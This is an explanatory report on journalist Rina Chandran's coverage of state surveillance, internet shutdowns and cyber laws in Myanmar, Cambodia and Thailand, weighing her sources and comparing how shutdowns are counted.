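# Rina Chandran's reporting on surveillance, internet shutdowns and digital repression in Southeast Asia

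## Rina Chandran's work and how her stories were made

Rina Chandran is a journalist who covers technology and its effects on society, mainly in Asia. From 2021 to 2023 she reported on how governments in Myanmar, Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam watched their citizens and restricted what they could do online. She did this work for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company Thomson Reuters. She is now a deputy editor at Rest of World, a nonprofit site founded in 2020 to cover places that technology reporting usually leaves out, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

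Her stories deal with several kinds of control that are easy to confuse. Watching people means recording where they go and whom they talk to, with street cameras, drones or equipment inside a phone network. Blocking a site stops users from reaching a particular address, such as Facebook's, while the rest of the internet keeps working. Cutting access shuts off the connection, or slows it until it is useless, in one district or a whole country. Hacking a phone means secretly installing software that lets an outsider read its messages and switch on its microphone. The differences matter for a reporter because anyone can notice that the internet is down, but people usually can't find out that their phone has been hacked or that a computer has matched their face to a photograph.

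### From business news to Rest of World

Chandran came to the subject from business journalism. She spent more than a dozen years in India, Singapore and New York with Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, according to a biography by Splice, an Asian media company. She also worked for the Indian newspaper Business Line and covered land and property rights for the Foundation from Mumbai, according to a World Economic Forum profile. She later became the Foundation's Asia technology correspondent.

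She joined Rest of World in 2024 as Southeast Asia editor. She became a deputy editor on 1 January 2025, overseeing coverage of China and Latin America and a series on labour and technology, according to *Rest of World promotes Chandran to deputy editor* (Roush, 2024), which drew on the site's own announcement. Rest of World's *Our Team* page lists her as deputy editor, based in San Francisco. The articles under her name in the media database Prowly are about AI research, a ride-hailing company and American tariffs. Her bylined reporting on surveillance in Southeast Asia seems to date from her years at the Foundation.

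The newsroom she wrote for has since closed. The Thomson Reuters Foundation started a humanitarian news service in 1997, broadened it to cover climate change, women's rights and human trafficking, and at its height employed about 45 journalists. It renamed the service Context in 2022. Funding from outside donors then ran out, and the Foundation planned to shut nearly all of the operation in February 2026, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters Foundation to close its news operation* (2026). The Context site remains online as an archive.

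### The main stories

Eight stories make up the core of her work on the subject:

- 18 March 2021: *Fears of 'digital dictatorship' as Myanmar deploys AI*, on protesters who believed that street cameras with facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing faces with stored images, were tracking them.
- 30 July 2021: *'Draconian' moves to control internet heighten surveillance fears in Asia*, a country-by-country guide to new internet and data laws.
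- December 2021: *In Thailand's Muslim south, phones cut off in surveillance crackdown*, on an order that made residents hand over fingerprints and a facial image to keep their SIM cards.
- January 2022: *A year after Myanmar coup, growing surveillance threatens lives*, which BusinessWorld reprinted in the Philippines, on phone checks, pressure on telecoms firms and a draft law restricting virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide a user's internet address and get round blocked sites.
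- 16 February 2022: *Cambodia's internet gateway raises fears of China-style surveillance*, on a plan to send all the country's internet traffic through a point the government controls.
- 19 September 2022: *Activists say China's new Silk Road equips autocrats with spy tech*, on Chinese surveillance systems in Cambodia and Myanmar.
- 29 December 2022: *Rising online crackdowns across Asia target citizens, Big Tech*, which she wrote from her own reporting and that of Sen Nguyen, on rules for removing social media posts in Vietnam and elsewhere.
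- Early 2023: *Thai activists to sue government over Pegasus spyware use*, on Israeli-made software that gives its operator control of an infected phone.

These stories exist in several versions. Reuters had distributed the Foundation's journalism since 2013, a former head of the Foundation recalled in The Baron's *Sad to see TRF news disappear at a time of global need* (2026), which helps explain why so many newspapers carried it. Headlines changed in republication, and dates and bylines were sometimes lost. The September 2022 story appeared at Eco-Business with no byline. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre kept its date and original dateline, Phnom Penh.

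The Foundation updated the July 2021 guide as new laws appeared, so its relative dates need particular care. In it Chandran dates Cambodia's gateway decree to "last week", but Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia Internet Censorship Control Expanded* (2021) records that Prime Minister Hun Sen signed the decree on 16 February. Part of the text must therefore date from that month, and a phrase such as "in recent months" does not reliably mean the months before July. The evidence for the date of the story on Thailand's south is its reference to warnings that Apple had sent to Thai activists "last month", which was November 2021.

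### Myanmar after the coup

Myanmar appears in four of the eight stories. The army had ruled the country for almost fifty years before it began to share power in 2011. According to BusinessWorld's copy of the January 2022 story, Myanmar let in several mobile networks over the next ten years, as it moved towards democracy, and bought drones, spyware and facial recognition software abroad. On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi and formed a military government, known as the junta, which inherited this equipment.

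Mass protests followed, and the security forces shot at the protesters. Chandran reported that the security forces had killed more than 200 people by 18 March. She also cited the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, which counted about 1,500 people killed and thousands arrested by the following January. Opponents of the coup took up arms during 2021, some of them alongside ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades, and the fighting grew into a civil war. Control of the country is still divided. Access Now found that at least six parties imposed internet shutdowns in Myanmar in 2024, the military regime far more than the rest. The army's allied party won elections that the military held in stages in December 2025 and January 2026.

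These conditions affected how Chandran reported on Myanmar. She wrote mostly from Bangkok, and the credit line of the March 2021 story lists additional reporting by a stringer, a freelance journalist whom the Foundation did not name.

### How a story is put together

Chandran opens that March 2021 story with the fear of being tracked, which she attributes to the protesters. She then quotes one of them, Win Pe Myaing, who told her that even before the protests, people in Yangon had been taking different routes home to avoid the cameras. She cites the rights organisation Human Rights Watch for the wider argument that the power to identify people in the street endangers opponents of the coup. This comes from a press statement by its researcher Manny Maung, not an interview.

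Chandran could not reach the Myanmar authorities for a response. The Chinese firm Huawei, which had supplied most of the equipment according to the news outlet Myanmar Now, did not reply to her. She therefore used the answer Huawei had given Human Rights Watch, that it provided standard equipment and the recognition technology on the cameras was not its own. Near the end, where a hurried reader would miss it, Chandran gives the story's most important qualification, that nobody could link any arrest to facial recognition because the authorities disclosed so little.

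The other stories follow much the same plan, with an affected person, a rights group, the official reason, and a company's answer or silence. In Cambodia the affected person is Sovann Chhay, an autistic teenager who spent nearly six months in jail over comments on the messaging app Telegram. In southern Thailand it is a teacher, Wannawawee Waeyoh, whose daily calls to his elderly mother stopped when the network cut off her phone. (The July 2021 guide is the exception. It goes law by law, and has critics and officials but no central character.)

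The quality of the official reply varies most. Officials appear to have spoken to Chandran directly in only two of the eight stories. In her story from Yala, in Thailand's south, a police commander argued that registering fingerprints and faces had reduced attacks triggered by mobile phones, and a military spokesperson defended the wider system. In the story with a Phnom Penh dateline, the Cambodian government spokesman Phay Siphan denied that the cameras were used to target activists. Elsewhere she relied on earlier official statements, made in parliament or to other reporters. Old statements can be a poor substitute for a direct reply. In January 2022, Chandran still gave the official reason for surveillance in Myanmar as a drive "to improve governance and curb crime", almost word for word the purpose she had given ten months earlier for cameras installed before the coup.

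Huawei, the Norwegian phone company Telenor, Facebook's owner Meta, Alphabet's YouTube and the spyware maker NSO Group did not respond to Chandran's requests for comment. A company's failure to respond doesn't prove anything about what it did, but it does mean that readers got its account of a sale or contract second-hand, if at all.

The choice of people also leans one way. None of the eight stories quotes an ordinary resident who is glad of the cameras or the new rules, so they cannot show how common either view is. There may well be such residents in Yala, part of a region where an insurgency had killed some 7,000 people over 16 years. The Foundation's stated purpose was to cover people who struggle to live freely or fairly, and its reporters went looking for them. Still, Chandran gives the official reason in every story, and Khan, in *Meet Context our new journalism platform*, cited the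 Thomson Reuters Trust Principles of accuracy, balance and freedom from bias as the newsroom's guide.

### The organisations she quotes

The same organisations return from story to story, and they do rather different work.

Human Rights Watch investigates abuses worldwide and publishes its findings, along with legal criticism of new laws. It appears in four of the eight stories. Access Now, a digital rights group, campaigns for privacy, free expression and access online. It fights state surveillance through lawsuits and counts internet shutdowns with a coalition of other groups. Its *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that there was at least one shutdown somewhere on every day of 2025.

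Two of the groups focus on online rights in Southeast Asia. Sutawan Chanprasert founded DigitalReach in 2019, and it covers eight countries from Myanmar to the Philippines, according to *Underscoring the challenges of promoting digital rights in Southeast Asia* (Palatino, 2023). The Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SafeNet) campaigns on similar issues. Its director, Damar Juniarto, explained to Chandran why governments wanted power over the large platforms as well as dissidents.

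Chandran quoted Debbie Stothard, founder of the advocacy group Alternative Asean Network on Burma, in her March 2021 and January 2022 stories on Myanmar. Fortify Rights, a human rights organisation, told her that security forces had stopped civilians in the street to check their phones. Her regular source on Cambodia was the Cambodian Center for Human Rights, a nonprofit that keeps its own count of people arrested over their online activity. It recorded at least 24 arrests between April and December 2020, and at least 35 in 2021. iLaw, a Thai legal nonprofit, helped investigate the Pegasus infections and then prepared lawsuits over them.

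At iLaw, the roles of witness, investigator and litigant overlapped. Yingcheep Atchanont, who worked there, told Chandran about infections on his own phone and planned to sue in his own name. He had a stake in how the public saw the Thai cases, though this does not make him unreliable, and few people knew them better. The Cross Cultural Foundation, which gave Chandran much of her information on southern Thailand, was also suing the regulator behind the SIM order. Sources also recur across stories, so the worry Stothard voices in both 2021 and 2022 is still one person's informed opinion.

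People who spoke to Chandran also took risks. A lawyer in Mandalay gave only a pseudonym, Hsu, for fear of reprisal. Anchana Heemmina, founder of the Thai rights group Duay Jai, used her real name when she told Chandran that the SIM order amounted to ethnic profiling. In the same story, a spokesperson for Thailand's Internal Security Operations Command, a military unit, defended the surveillance system. In June 2026 an appeal court ordered the Command to compensate Anchana and another activist for smear campaigns, and a new wave of online attacks on her followed in July, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Investigate Online Attacks Against Rights Defenders* (2026).

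### What this kind of sourcing can prove

Readers can check much of what Chandran reported. They can compare her account of Cambodia's decree with its text, and courts keep records of charges and sentences. Witnesses can also speak with authority about their own lives. Wannawawee, for example, knew that his mother's line had gone dead and could show that he had already registered the SIM with his national identity card.

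People who live under surveillance know much less about how it works. Protesters cannot see what happens to camera footage, so Win Pe Myaing could say only that "we believe the police and the military are using the system". Yingcheep knew that someone had infected his phone with Pegasus ten times, but told Context that he had no evidence of who had bought or deployed the software. Rights groups can sometimes learn more from technical tests or leaked documents, but sometimes they can only estimate. In Thailand's south, where there was no official figure, Pornpen Khongkachonkiet of the Cross Cultural Foundation estimated that about a third of nearly a million SIM cards had been cut off or were at risk.

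Some of the most important facts in the stories come from other newsrooms. Reuters, whose journalists work separately from the Foundation's, uncovered the secret orders to install interception equipment in Myanmar's phone networks. Myanmar Now reported Huawei's share of the cameras, and Cambodian media reported the number of Chinese cameras in Phnom Penh. Chandran credits them each time.

The quotations in Chandran's stories don't reveal what she thinks. "Digital dictatorship" is Win Pe Myaing's phrase, and "Orwellian" comes from John Quinley of Fortify Rights. When she describes something without attribution, however, the newsroom itself vouches for the description. In the BusinessWorld copy of the January 2022 story, she calls the campaign against VPNs "the latest attack on digital rights in Myanmar" without citing a source, and she describes Cambodia's gateway as "China-style" in the same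 way. A reader may fairly ask for evidence that the comparison with China holds. But even these phrases went through an editor, so they are weak evidence of her private opinions.

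## Street cameras and imported surveillance technology

Safe City, Myanmar's programme of networked street cameras, began under the elected government. The system in the capital, Naypyidaw, started operating in December 2020, seven weeks before the coup, and the junta then took it over.

### How a Safe City system works

Naypyidaw started with 335 Huawei cameras in eight townships, according to Human Rights Watch. Software picks out faces and licence plates in the footage, compares them with a list of wanted people and vehicles, and alerts the authorities when it finds a match.

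License plates are easier to match than faces because a plate number is either on the list or it isn't. With faces, the software can only measure how similar two images are, and whoever runs it has to decide how much similarity counts as a match. A looser setting misses fewer people but produces more false alarms. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, found in *Who buys and controls the CCTV?* (2022) that the elected government never explained how its system worked or how it would handle the data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the system is wrong.

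Myint Swe, the project's top adviser, said in Myanmar Now's *Hundreds of Huawei CCTV cameras with facial recognition go live in Naypyitaw* that the system would recognise anyone with a criminal history who entered the city and could work out where a car had been from its plate. The police run the control centre and keep footage for sixty days, up from six with the old cameras. They had used the six-day limit as an excuse after a suspect in the 2017 murder of Ko Ni, a government legal adviser, escaped in Naypyidaw.

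Longer storage also lets the police go back and look for someone they weren't interested in at the time. They can do this with footage from ordinary cameras by running facial recognition software on it later. A city that has smart cameras, meanwhile, may not be using them to match many faces.

### The March 2021 story

Win Pe Myaing, the protester who spoke of a "digital dictatorship", told Chandran that the regime was using technology "to track and arrest citizens". But he lived in Yangon, which Human Rights Watch listed as a later stage of Safe City, after Naypyidaw and Mandalay. Yangon did have almost 3,000 cameras, though ARTICLE 19 found no public information on whether any used AI.

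He had good reason to think that the security forces were watching, because pictures of soldiers monitoring the protests from a Yangon traffic control centre had spread on social media in February 2021. He had much less reason to think that software was recognising his face. Chandran mentions the cameras of Naypyidaw, Yangon and Mandalay together, so a reader could easily believe that all three cities were using facial recognition, when only Naypyidaw is known to have switched it on.

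The two experts she quotes were more careful and spoke about what the junta could do. Manny Maung of Human Rights Watch warned that the authorities could identify people in the street, follow their movements and relationships, and single them out by ethnicity or religion. Debbie Stothard thought that if the junta wasn't already using digital technology against protesters, its use was "inevitable - and imminent". On 13 February the junta had suspended the section of a 2017 privacy law that required a court order for surveillance.

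Some residents covered the cameras, and young activists built phone maps showing the locations of police, roadblocks and water cannon. Chandran cites Stothard as saying that nobody could link an arrest to facial recognition. The statement is somewhat more credible because Stothard was a critic of the junta and would have had good reason to mention a case if she knew of one.

### Huawei's reply

Huawei said that its equipment was standard and that the recognition software was someone else's. It also told Human Rights Watch that it took no part in running the system or in storing or processing the data. Human Rights Watch noted that Huawei did not clarify whether it had sold the cameras without recognition technology or had subcontracted other firms to install it.

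The reply is plausible for Naypyidaw. Two local companies, Linn IT Solution and Naung Yoe, won the tenders to build the control centre and install the cameras. People who had worked on such projects later told Reuters that local contractors sometimes used facial recognition software from companies in Myanmar or the region, because Chinese licences were expensive.

Huawei can't easily describe itself as a neutral supplier of parts in Mandalay, where it signed the contract itself. Under the proposal, it would supply software as well as recording equipment, oversee the installers and give the regional government technical support. Huawei Myanmar's head of communication, Zhou Kai, also told Myanmar Now that "this Huawei system will improve the police task force's capability".

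### The September 2022 story

Chandran wrote about cameras again eighteen months later, with China as the main subject. The story opens at a strike outside NagaWorld, a casino and hotel complex in Phnom Penh. The strikers wanted their employer to take back nearly 400 colleagues it had laid off. Drones flew low over the crowd and hovered above each speaker. Chhim Sithar, a 34-year-old union leader, said the strikers knew the drones were recording them and would wave at them. Police arrested her and more than a dozen others at a protest in January 2022, and she spent nine weeks in jail.

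NagaCorp, the casino's owner, called the strike illegal and described the layoffs as a "mutual separation plan" to save money during the pandemic. The police said the strike threatened public order.

The scene is good evidence of open, intimidating surveillance. Chhim Sithar said it was exhausting to feel watched all the time, and she and her fellow protesters had begun to hold more meetings in person with their phones off. The scene is weaker evidence about Chinese technology, because Chandran doesn't report who made the drones and the police had little need for software to find a union leader at a public protest.

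The link to China rests mainly on local media reports that China had installed more than 1,000 cameras in Phnom Penh as part of a new national system. Phay Siphan, the government spokesman, denied that the cameras targeted activists or union leaders and said they were for crime and traffic offences. Chak Sopheap, who heads the Cambodian Center for Human Rights, said the government had disclosed nothing about what data it collected or how it used them. Without that information, nobody outside the government can check the denial.

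Hsu, the lawyer who used a pseudonym, gave legal aid to political prisoners in Mandalay and wore a mask on prison visits to avoid being recognised. Hsu told Chandran that "the police submit CCTV records as evidence in the court". This is the best first-hand evidence about cameras in either story, because a defence lawyer is in a position to know what the police submit. It doesn't show how the police identified the people in the recordings, and an officer or informer might have recognised them.

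ARTICLE 19 reports that special police had already used camera footage in legal cases against activists under the elected government that preceded the junta.

### The Digital Silk Road

Chandran links the two countries through the Digital Silk Road, the part of China's Belt and Road Initiative that supplies telecoms, data and surveillance systems abroad. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimated that more than 50 countries in the initiative were adopting Chinese AI surveillance technology. His figure doesn't measure how governments use the technology, but he spoke of its "obvious potential to deepen repression" in authoritarian states.

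Lindsay Gorman, of another American think tank that the story calls the Alliance to Secure Democracy, had a separate worry about who stores, owns and benefits from the data. She saw a risk that the Chinese state could use these systems to amass information on people's political opinions. The story contains no case of this happening in Cambodia or Myanmar. Chandran could not reach the Chinese embassy in Phnom Penh, but she reports that Chinese authorities say monitoring is vital against crime and Covid-19.

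Thibaut (2026), in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, explains that Beijing directs the Digital Silk Road less centrally than the name suggests. The Chinese government sets broad priorities, a few large technology firms start and carry out most of the projects, and existing commercial deals are sometimes labelled Digital Silk Road projects afterwards. The firms gain influence by selling networks, data centres and applications as a bundle. Once a government has bought one layer, it finds it easier to buy the next from the same supplier and expensive to switch to another.

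### Do imports drive repression?

The headline of the September 2022 story gives activists' view that the new Silk Road "equips autocrats with spy tech". Myanmar is an awkward example, because the government that ordered the Safe City cameras had won an election. Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), argued that the cameras would make up for a shortage of police. Mandalay's police already had a command centre with 80 cameras in December 2015, before the NLD took office.

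In the story that BusinessWorld reprinted in January 2022, Raman Jit Singh Chima, Asia policy director at Access Now, told Chandran that the equipment the junta was using had been available before the coup. "No matter the intent or character of any political administration", he said, any later regime can use the surveillance system it leaves behind.

Myanmar's experience fits his argument closely. The junta inherited cameras, control rooms and police who knew how to run them, and Mandalay's unfinished project reportedly passed to the military in May 2021. The elected government had passed no data protection law that might have slowed anyone down. (Such a law might not have survived for long, given what happened to the privacy law.)

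But the word "inherited" overstates the break between the two governments, because the Home Affairs Ministry, which commands the police, had stayed under military influence throughout the NLD years. The junta also soon ordered its own cameras. If the NLD had bought none, the generals would probably have started later and had to build more, but it's hard to believe they would have gone without them.

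ARTICLE 19 and its partner, Digital Rights Collective, argue that local demand matters more than the supplier. The researchers searched 1,932 government tender documents from 2020 and found 11 for surveillance equipment. The buyers included regional police, city committees, a university of foreign languages and the electricity ministry. Most asked for cameras or "necessary equipment" without stating what it should be able to do. The researchers argue that the local press focused on whether Huawei would spy for China, and so paid too little attention to how Myanmar's own officials were buying the technology.

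Mandalay is the researchers' best example. The regional government first gave Huawei the contract without a tender, saying the project was in the public interest, but the national communications ministry objected. In May 2020 the regional government invited other firms to beat Huawei's offer, and Huawei won again. In Naypyidaw and Yangon, local firms won the tenders but bought Huawei equipment. Activists interviewed by the researchers attributed this to price.

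Su Mon Thazin Aung comes close to the opposite conclusion in Fulcrum's early 2026 analysis, *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*. She argues that digital repression now depends less on strong domestic institutions than on a foreign seller willing to supply the technology. Her evidence is that the regime's ability to monitor people has grown faster than its ability to govern.

The two arguments are partly compatible. Officials in Myanmar wanted cameras for their own reasons, and cheap Chinese equipment let them get far more than local industry could have built. Huawei also took an active part. It received Myanmar's police chief in China in 2019 and worked with the district police on the crime survey that decided which three Mandalay townships would get cameras. Nobody published the survey, and residents told ARTICLE 19's researchers that the chosen areas were poorer than the rest of the city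 but did not seem to have more crime.

The record doesn't support the stronger claim that imported surveillance technology drives repression. The army shot protesters in cities where no facial recognition system is known to have been running.

### More cities

In July 2022, Reuters reported that local authorities had started camera systems for at least five more cities since the coup, citing three people who had worked on the projects (reprinted by Inquirer as *Myanmar's junta rolls out Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities*, 2022). The previous government had installed or planned systems in five cities. Mawlamyine, the country's fourth-largest city, had more than 200 cameras made by the Chinese firm Dahua. One source said the junta wanted systems in all fourteen of Myanmar's states and regions.

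Reuters said its reporters could not see the tenders or visit the cities, and its sources had no evidence of what the junta intended. Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer, said it had never sold directly to Myanmar's authorities and had sold no facial recognition technology into the country. It did not answer when Reuters asked whether others had sold its hardware there. Nyi Thuta, an army captain who defected after the coup, described control rooms where soldiers watched the camera feeds, but Reuters could not verify his account.

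ARTICLE 19 published its study a month later. In it, the organization asserts that the junta was using facial recognition cameras to track people down, but lists the systems' capabilities and the extent of their use among the things its researchers could not find out. On protesters' fears, it cites Chandran's March 2021 story twice, including Win Pe Myaing's words about a digital dictatorship, so the study is not fully independent confirmation of her reporting.

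### Arrests and face matching

By 2025 the junta had also begun to use surveillance technology at checkpoints. Its Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) checks travellers and hotel guests against a database of wanted people. DVB's *Resistance forces seize military outpost in Karen State* cites a pro-regime media report that police used the system to arrest 1,657 "fugitives" between 7 March and 21 May 2025. The authorities also claimed they could identify a person from a facial image alone.

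Later accounts tend to combine the two claims. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*, a submission to the United Nations, gives the military's claim as 1,657 people whose images matched the database. DVB reports that the software alerts police when someone on the list appears, but does not report how many of the arrests began with a facial recognition match. The figure comes from a government that benefits if its opponents believe it can find them anywhere.

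Sources in Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) said that officials at checkpoints were manually checking personal details against the digitised national database. Ma Mee Mee, a medical student who had left her studies in protest at the coup, watched a policeman type data from passengers' identity cards into a tablet. In Mon State, scanners read smart cards or national registration numbers, according to BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*. EU SEE's *Myanmar Intensifies Digital Repression Infrastructure* reports that police used the system to go through hotel guest lists before arresting several striking nurses and teachers on a pilgrimage to Bagan in September 2025.

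It isn't clear whether the street cameras feed this system. Htaike Htaike Aung (2025), in *Myanmar Military Junta's Increasingly Powerful Surveillance Ecosystem Over Four Years*, writes only that the camera network is "presumed" to be part of it. The origin of the software is also disputed. Some outlets credit Russia and others Huawei, while a resistance group's database cited in Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) lists both. Frontier Myanmar could not confirm any of this.

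Two sources state outright that cameras have led to arrests through face matching. Su Mon Thazin Aung writes that protesters have been arrested this way since 2021, and Human Rights Myanmar told the United Nations in November 2025 that the military identifies protesters by matching surveillance data against identity-card records. Neither describes a specific case of software identifying a protester from street footage. Human Rights Myanmar says its knowledge of the technology comes from leaks, partner organisations and whistleblowers, and Su Mon Thazin Aung quotes a security specialist who said only that the 2025 arrests "appeared" to involve automated matches of names, numbers and faces. An industry insider told her that the system was not yet fully integrated and that the authorities still relied heavily on informers and hand-made lists.

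There is fairly good evidence that the junta catches people by checking their identities against a database. The evidence that face matching is responsible for many of the arrests is weak, though it may well have led to some. The junta publishes no records that would let anyone count these arrests, and people whom police stop at checkpoints have no way of knowing why they were stopped.

People who have to travel now pay brokers with contacts in the administration to check the database for them. A teacher in Yangon who had joined the strikes against the coup paid 70,000 kyat, about $16, and learned that his entry did not mention the strikes.

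## Internet shutdowns and laws for controlling the internet

At about three in the morning on 1 February 2021, soldiers entered the offices of Myanmar's telecoms companies and told them to turn off their services. The companies could reconnect people only after blocking social networks and many independent news sites, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *How the military blocked independent media during the 2025-6 elections* (2026). The junta ordered a national blackout on 6 February, after the first street protests, and lifted it a day later. By the end of the month it was cutting the internet every night, according to Beh's *Myanmar's internet shutdown* (2021), written for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. The night cuts frightened people because soldiers were making many of their arrests in night raids.

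### How a shutdown works

A government that can command the phone companies needs little technology to shut down internet access. It orders them to stop carrying data in the places it names. Most of Myanmar has only mobile and wireless internet, so people there can't switch to a cable connection. Ordinary phone calls may still work, though the army sometimes cuts those too.

Two foreign operators, Telenor and Ooredoo, have since sold their businesses in Myanmar and left. Access Now's *Myanmar's digital dictatorship* lists all four remaining mobile companies as owned by the military or linked to it, so they are unlikely to put up much resistance to shutdown orders. The group also cites reports that the air force can block signals without the companies' help, by flying scout aircraft with jamming equipment over a town before bombing it.

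National blackouts disrupt the banks and businesses that a government needs. The junta restored the internet in Yangon and other areas it controlled, and kept it off in places where people were fighting back. Authorities under the elected government had set a precedent in June 2019, when they cut off more than a million people in Rakhine and Chin states, citing an emergency during an insurgency. A year later, they were prosecuting the poet Maung Saungkha over a protest against the shutdown.

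### Sagaing in 2022

In September 2022, the Foundation described the effects of a long local shutdown in a story still available on Eco-Business as *In Myanmar's rebel strongholds, internet can mean life or death*. That copy has no byline, so there is no basis for crediting the story to Chandran.

Zaw Myint Thein, a watermelon farmer in the north-western region of Sagaing, had gone without internet for more than a year. He could no longer sell his crop online and his son could not study. He said junta forces had ambushed a nearby village in May and killed nine people, who "didn't get any information ahead of time". Thin Thin, from Ayadaw township, gave a similar account of attacks in August.

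Neither of them could know whether a message would have saved anyone. But many people in Myanmar relied on Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp, which stop working when mobile data is cut, so it is plausible that no warning arrived. Access Now counted at least 54 of the country's 330 townships without internet at the time. Its analyst Wai Phyo Myint said that bus and truck drivers couldn't find out which roads were safe, and that some regions were running out of basic medicine.

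It is harder to establish that the army cuts the internet in order to attack. At least 17 of the junta's shutdowns in 2024 correlated with airstrikes on civilians, according to Access Now figures in DW's *Myanmar* (2025). Some overlap is likely anyway, because the army both fights and imposes shutdowns mainly in areas its opponents hold. Better evidence comes from Tamu township in Sagaing, where local junta forces cut the internet and phone lines in January 2025 during airstrikes on nearby towns. An aid worker quoted by Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, said that people there watched their phones and ran to underground shelters when the signal dropped. They had evidently seen airstrikes follow a loss of signal often enough to expect them.

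The junta's spokesman did not answer the Foundation's questions. Early on, the military had said shutdowns were for "stability" and would stop fake news.

### Why the counts disagree

Access Now recorded 15 internet shutdowns in Myanmar in 2021 and 85 in 2024. Its *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026) reports at least 95 in 2025, the most of any country for a second year.

The junta imposed 76 shutdowns in each of the last two years, so others accounted for all of the latest increase. In 2025 these included the Arakan Army and the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, with three each, and the National Unity Government, which opponents of the coup set up, with one. Thai authorities twice cut off communities on the Myanmar side of the border to pressure online scam operations. The scammers switched to generators and Starlink, the satellite internet service, and sold electricity to their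 neighbours at a high markup.

Satellite connections have also become a target. More than 60 areas under resistance control had satellite internet by early 2025, according to Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Internet Shutdowns*. Rosson and Anthonio count eight shutdowns of such services in Myanmar during 2025. The six parties responsible closed Starlink cafés, arrested owners or took their equipment. Resistance forces that did this said they were trying to stop leaks of information about the junta's airstrikes, which may be sincere, but the shutdowns still cut residents off.

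Access Now's *#KeepItOn Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project* explains that the group roughly counts decisions by someone in authority, so the rise from 15 to 95 does not mean that shutdowns became six times worse. A national blackout counts as one shutdown, and so does a cut in one town that lasts more than an hour. If the junta replaces one national order with twenty local ones, the total goes up even though fewer people may be offline. The group also adds cases it previously missed, which is why its global figure for 2023 has grown from 283 to 289.

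The Myanmar Internet Project recorded 329 shutdowns between the coup and early 2025. Athan, a Myanmar free-expression group, counted townships instead and found that all 330 had lost phone or internet service at some point. This is compatible with Access Now's figure of 54 townships, which counts those offline at a single moment in 2022.

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, shares Access Now's definition of a shutdown but applies it differently. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* excludes disruptions caused by malicious activity, whereas Access Now includes cyberattacks and airstrikes on infrastructure. The Internet Society counts a blocked service only if the block is national and the service is among the country's ten most popular. It also labels each case as acknowledged, confirmed or unconfirmed, which is helpful in countries where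 the authorities rarely admit to shutdowns.

These figures are probably too low for Myanmar. Access Now believes the junta has imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody documented because activists are in danger and the people who could report a shutdown have lost their connection. India looks worse in such tables partly because its courts require officials to publish shutdown orders.

### Myanmar's cyber law

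The junta sent telecoms companies a draft cybersecurity law on 9 February 2021, eight days after the coup, and gave them until 15 February to comment. In her guide to new internet laws, Chandran highlighted a requirement that companies keep users' names, identity card numbers and addresses for up to three years and hand them over on request. Companies would also have to remove "misinformation and disinformation" and anything that officials thought disrupted unity or peace. The authorities said the bill would protect the public, prevent crime and stop people from using technology to harm the state.

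Linda Lakhdhir, Asia legal adviser at Human Rights Watch, objected that it would give the military "almost unlimited power to access user data". Chandran took the quotation from a press statement by Human Rights Watch (2021). She also credits Lakhdhir with the word "draconian", which appears in her headline, but in the statement that word is in the organisation's own opening sentence, not in Lakhdhir's quotation.

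The junta shelved the draft after companies and campaigners protested, then revived it in January 2022 with a ban on using VPNs without permission. Demand for VPNs had risen by 7,200 per cent within hours of the block on Facebook, according to the research group Top10VPN. The activist Thinzar Shunlei Yi told Chandran that people used them for education, everyday transactions and information about Covid-19. "When we are punished for using VPNs, it's like killing us," she said in the story BusinessWorld reprinted.

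John Quinley of Fortify Rights called Myanmar's cybersecurity bill a "clear and existential threat" to anyone who opposed the junta. Chandran also quoted a statement from Access Now's *the Myanmar junta's Cybersecurity Law would be a disaster for human rights* that the bill would mean the death of online civic space. Ten foreign chambers of commerce objected too, saying the draft would disrupt the flow of information and their members' ability to operate (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

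Chandran reported that the law was expected within weeks, but the junta's governing body, the State Administration Council, did not adopt it until 1 January 2025, and by then the text had changed.

| | February 2021 draft | January 2022 draft | Law of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | Platforms keep it for up to three years, where the government chooses | Same | Platforms keep it for three years, with no rule on where |
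| VPNs | No ban on use | Up to three years in prison for unauthorised use, up to one year for unlicensed sellers | One to six months in prison, a fine, or both, for establishing or providing one without permission |
| False information | Up to three years in prison for posting it to cause panic, "loss of trust" or division | One to three years in prison | No such offence, but platforms must remove "false news or rumors" |
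| Closing services | Ministry may suspend or ban them and shut down networks | Ministry may suspend or ban them | Ministry may suspend or close digital platforms |

Section 2 of the State Administration Council's *Cybersecurity Law* (2025) left the law's effective date to a notification issued after the junta adopted it. That notification set the date as 30 July 2025, as The Star's *Myanmar enforces Cybersecurity Law, targeting unauthorised online gambling and VPN services* (2025) confirms. Fulcrum's article wrongly gives the date as 1 January.

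Sources still disagree on whether an ordinary person may use a VPN. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar's cyber law a serious threat to privacy, speech, and security* concludes that the junta dropped the penalty for individual users and now targets unlicensed sellers. DW reported that installing or using a VPN could still lead to six months in prison. Lincoln Legal Services (Myanmar), a Yangon law firm that translated the law, notes in *Newsletter 201* (2025) that online instructions for how to "establish a VPN" tell the reader to download an app and press "Connect", and advises that having such an app on a phone carries a risk of prosecution.

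The narrower reading fits the text better. The law defines a VPN as a separate network set up within another one, and someone who opens an app is joining a network that a company has already set up. Prosecutors need the ministry's permission to bring any case under the law, and the VPN offence is not on its list of "cognizable" offences, for which police can normally arrest people without a warrant. But the wording of the law gives people little protection at checkpoints. Security forces were already fining and arresting people over VPNs in January 2022, three years before the law existed.

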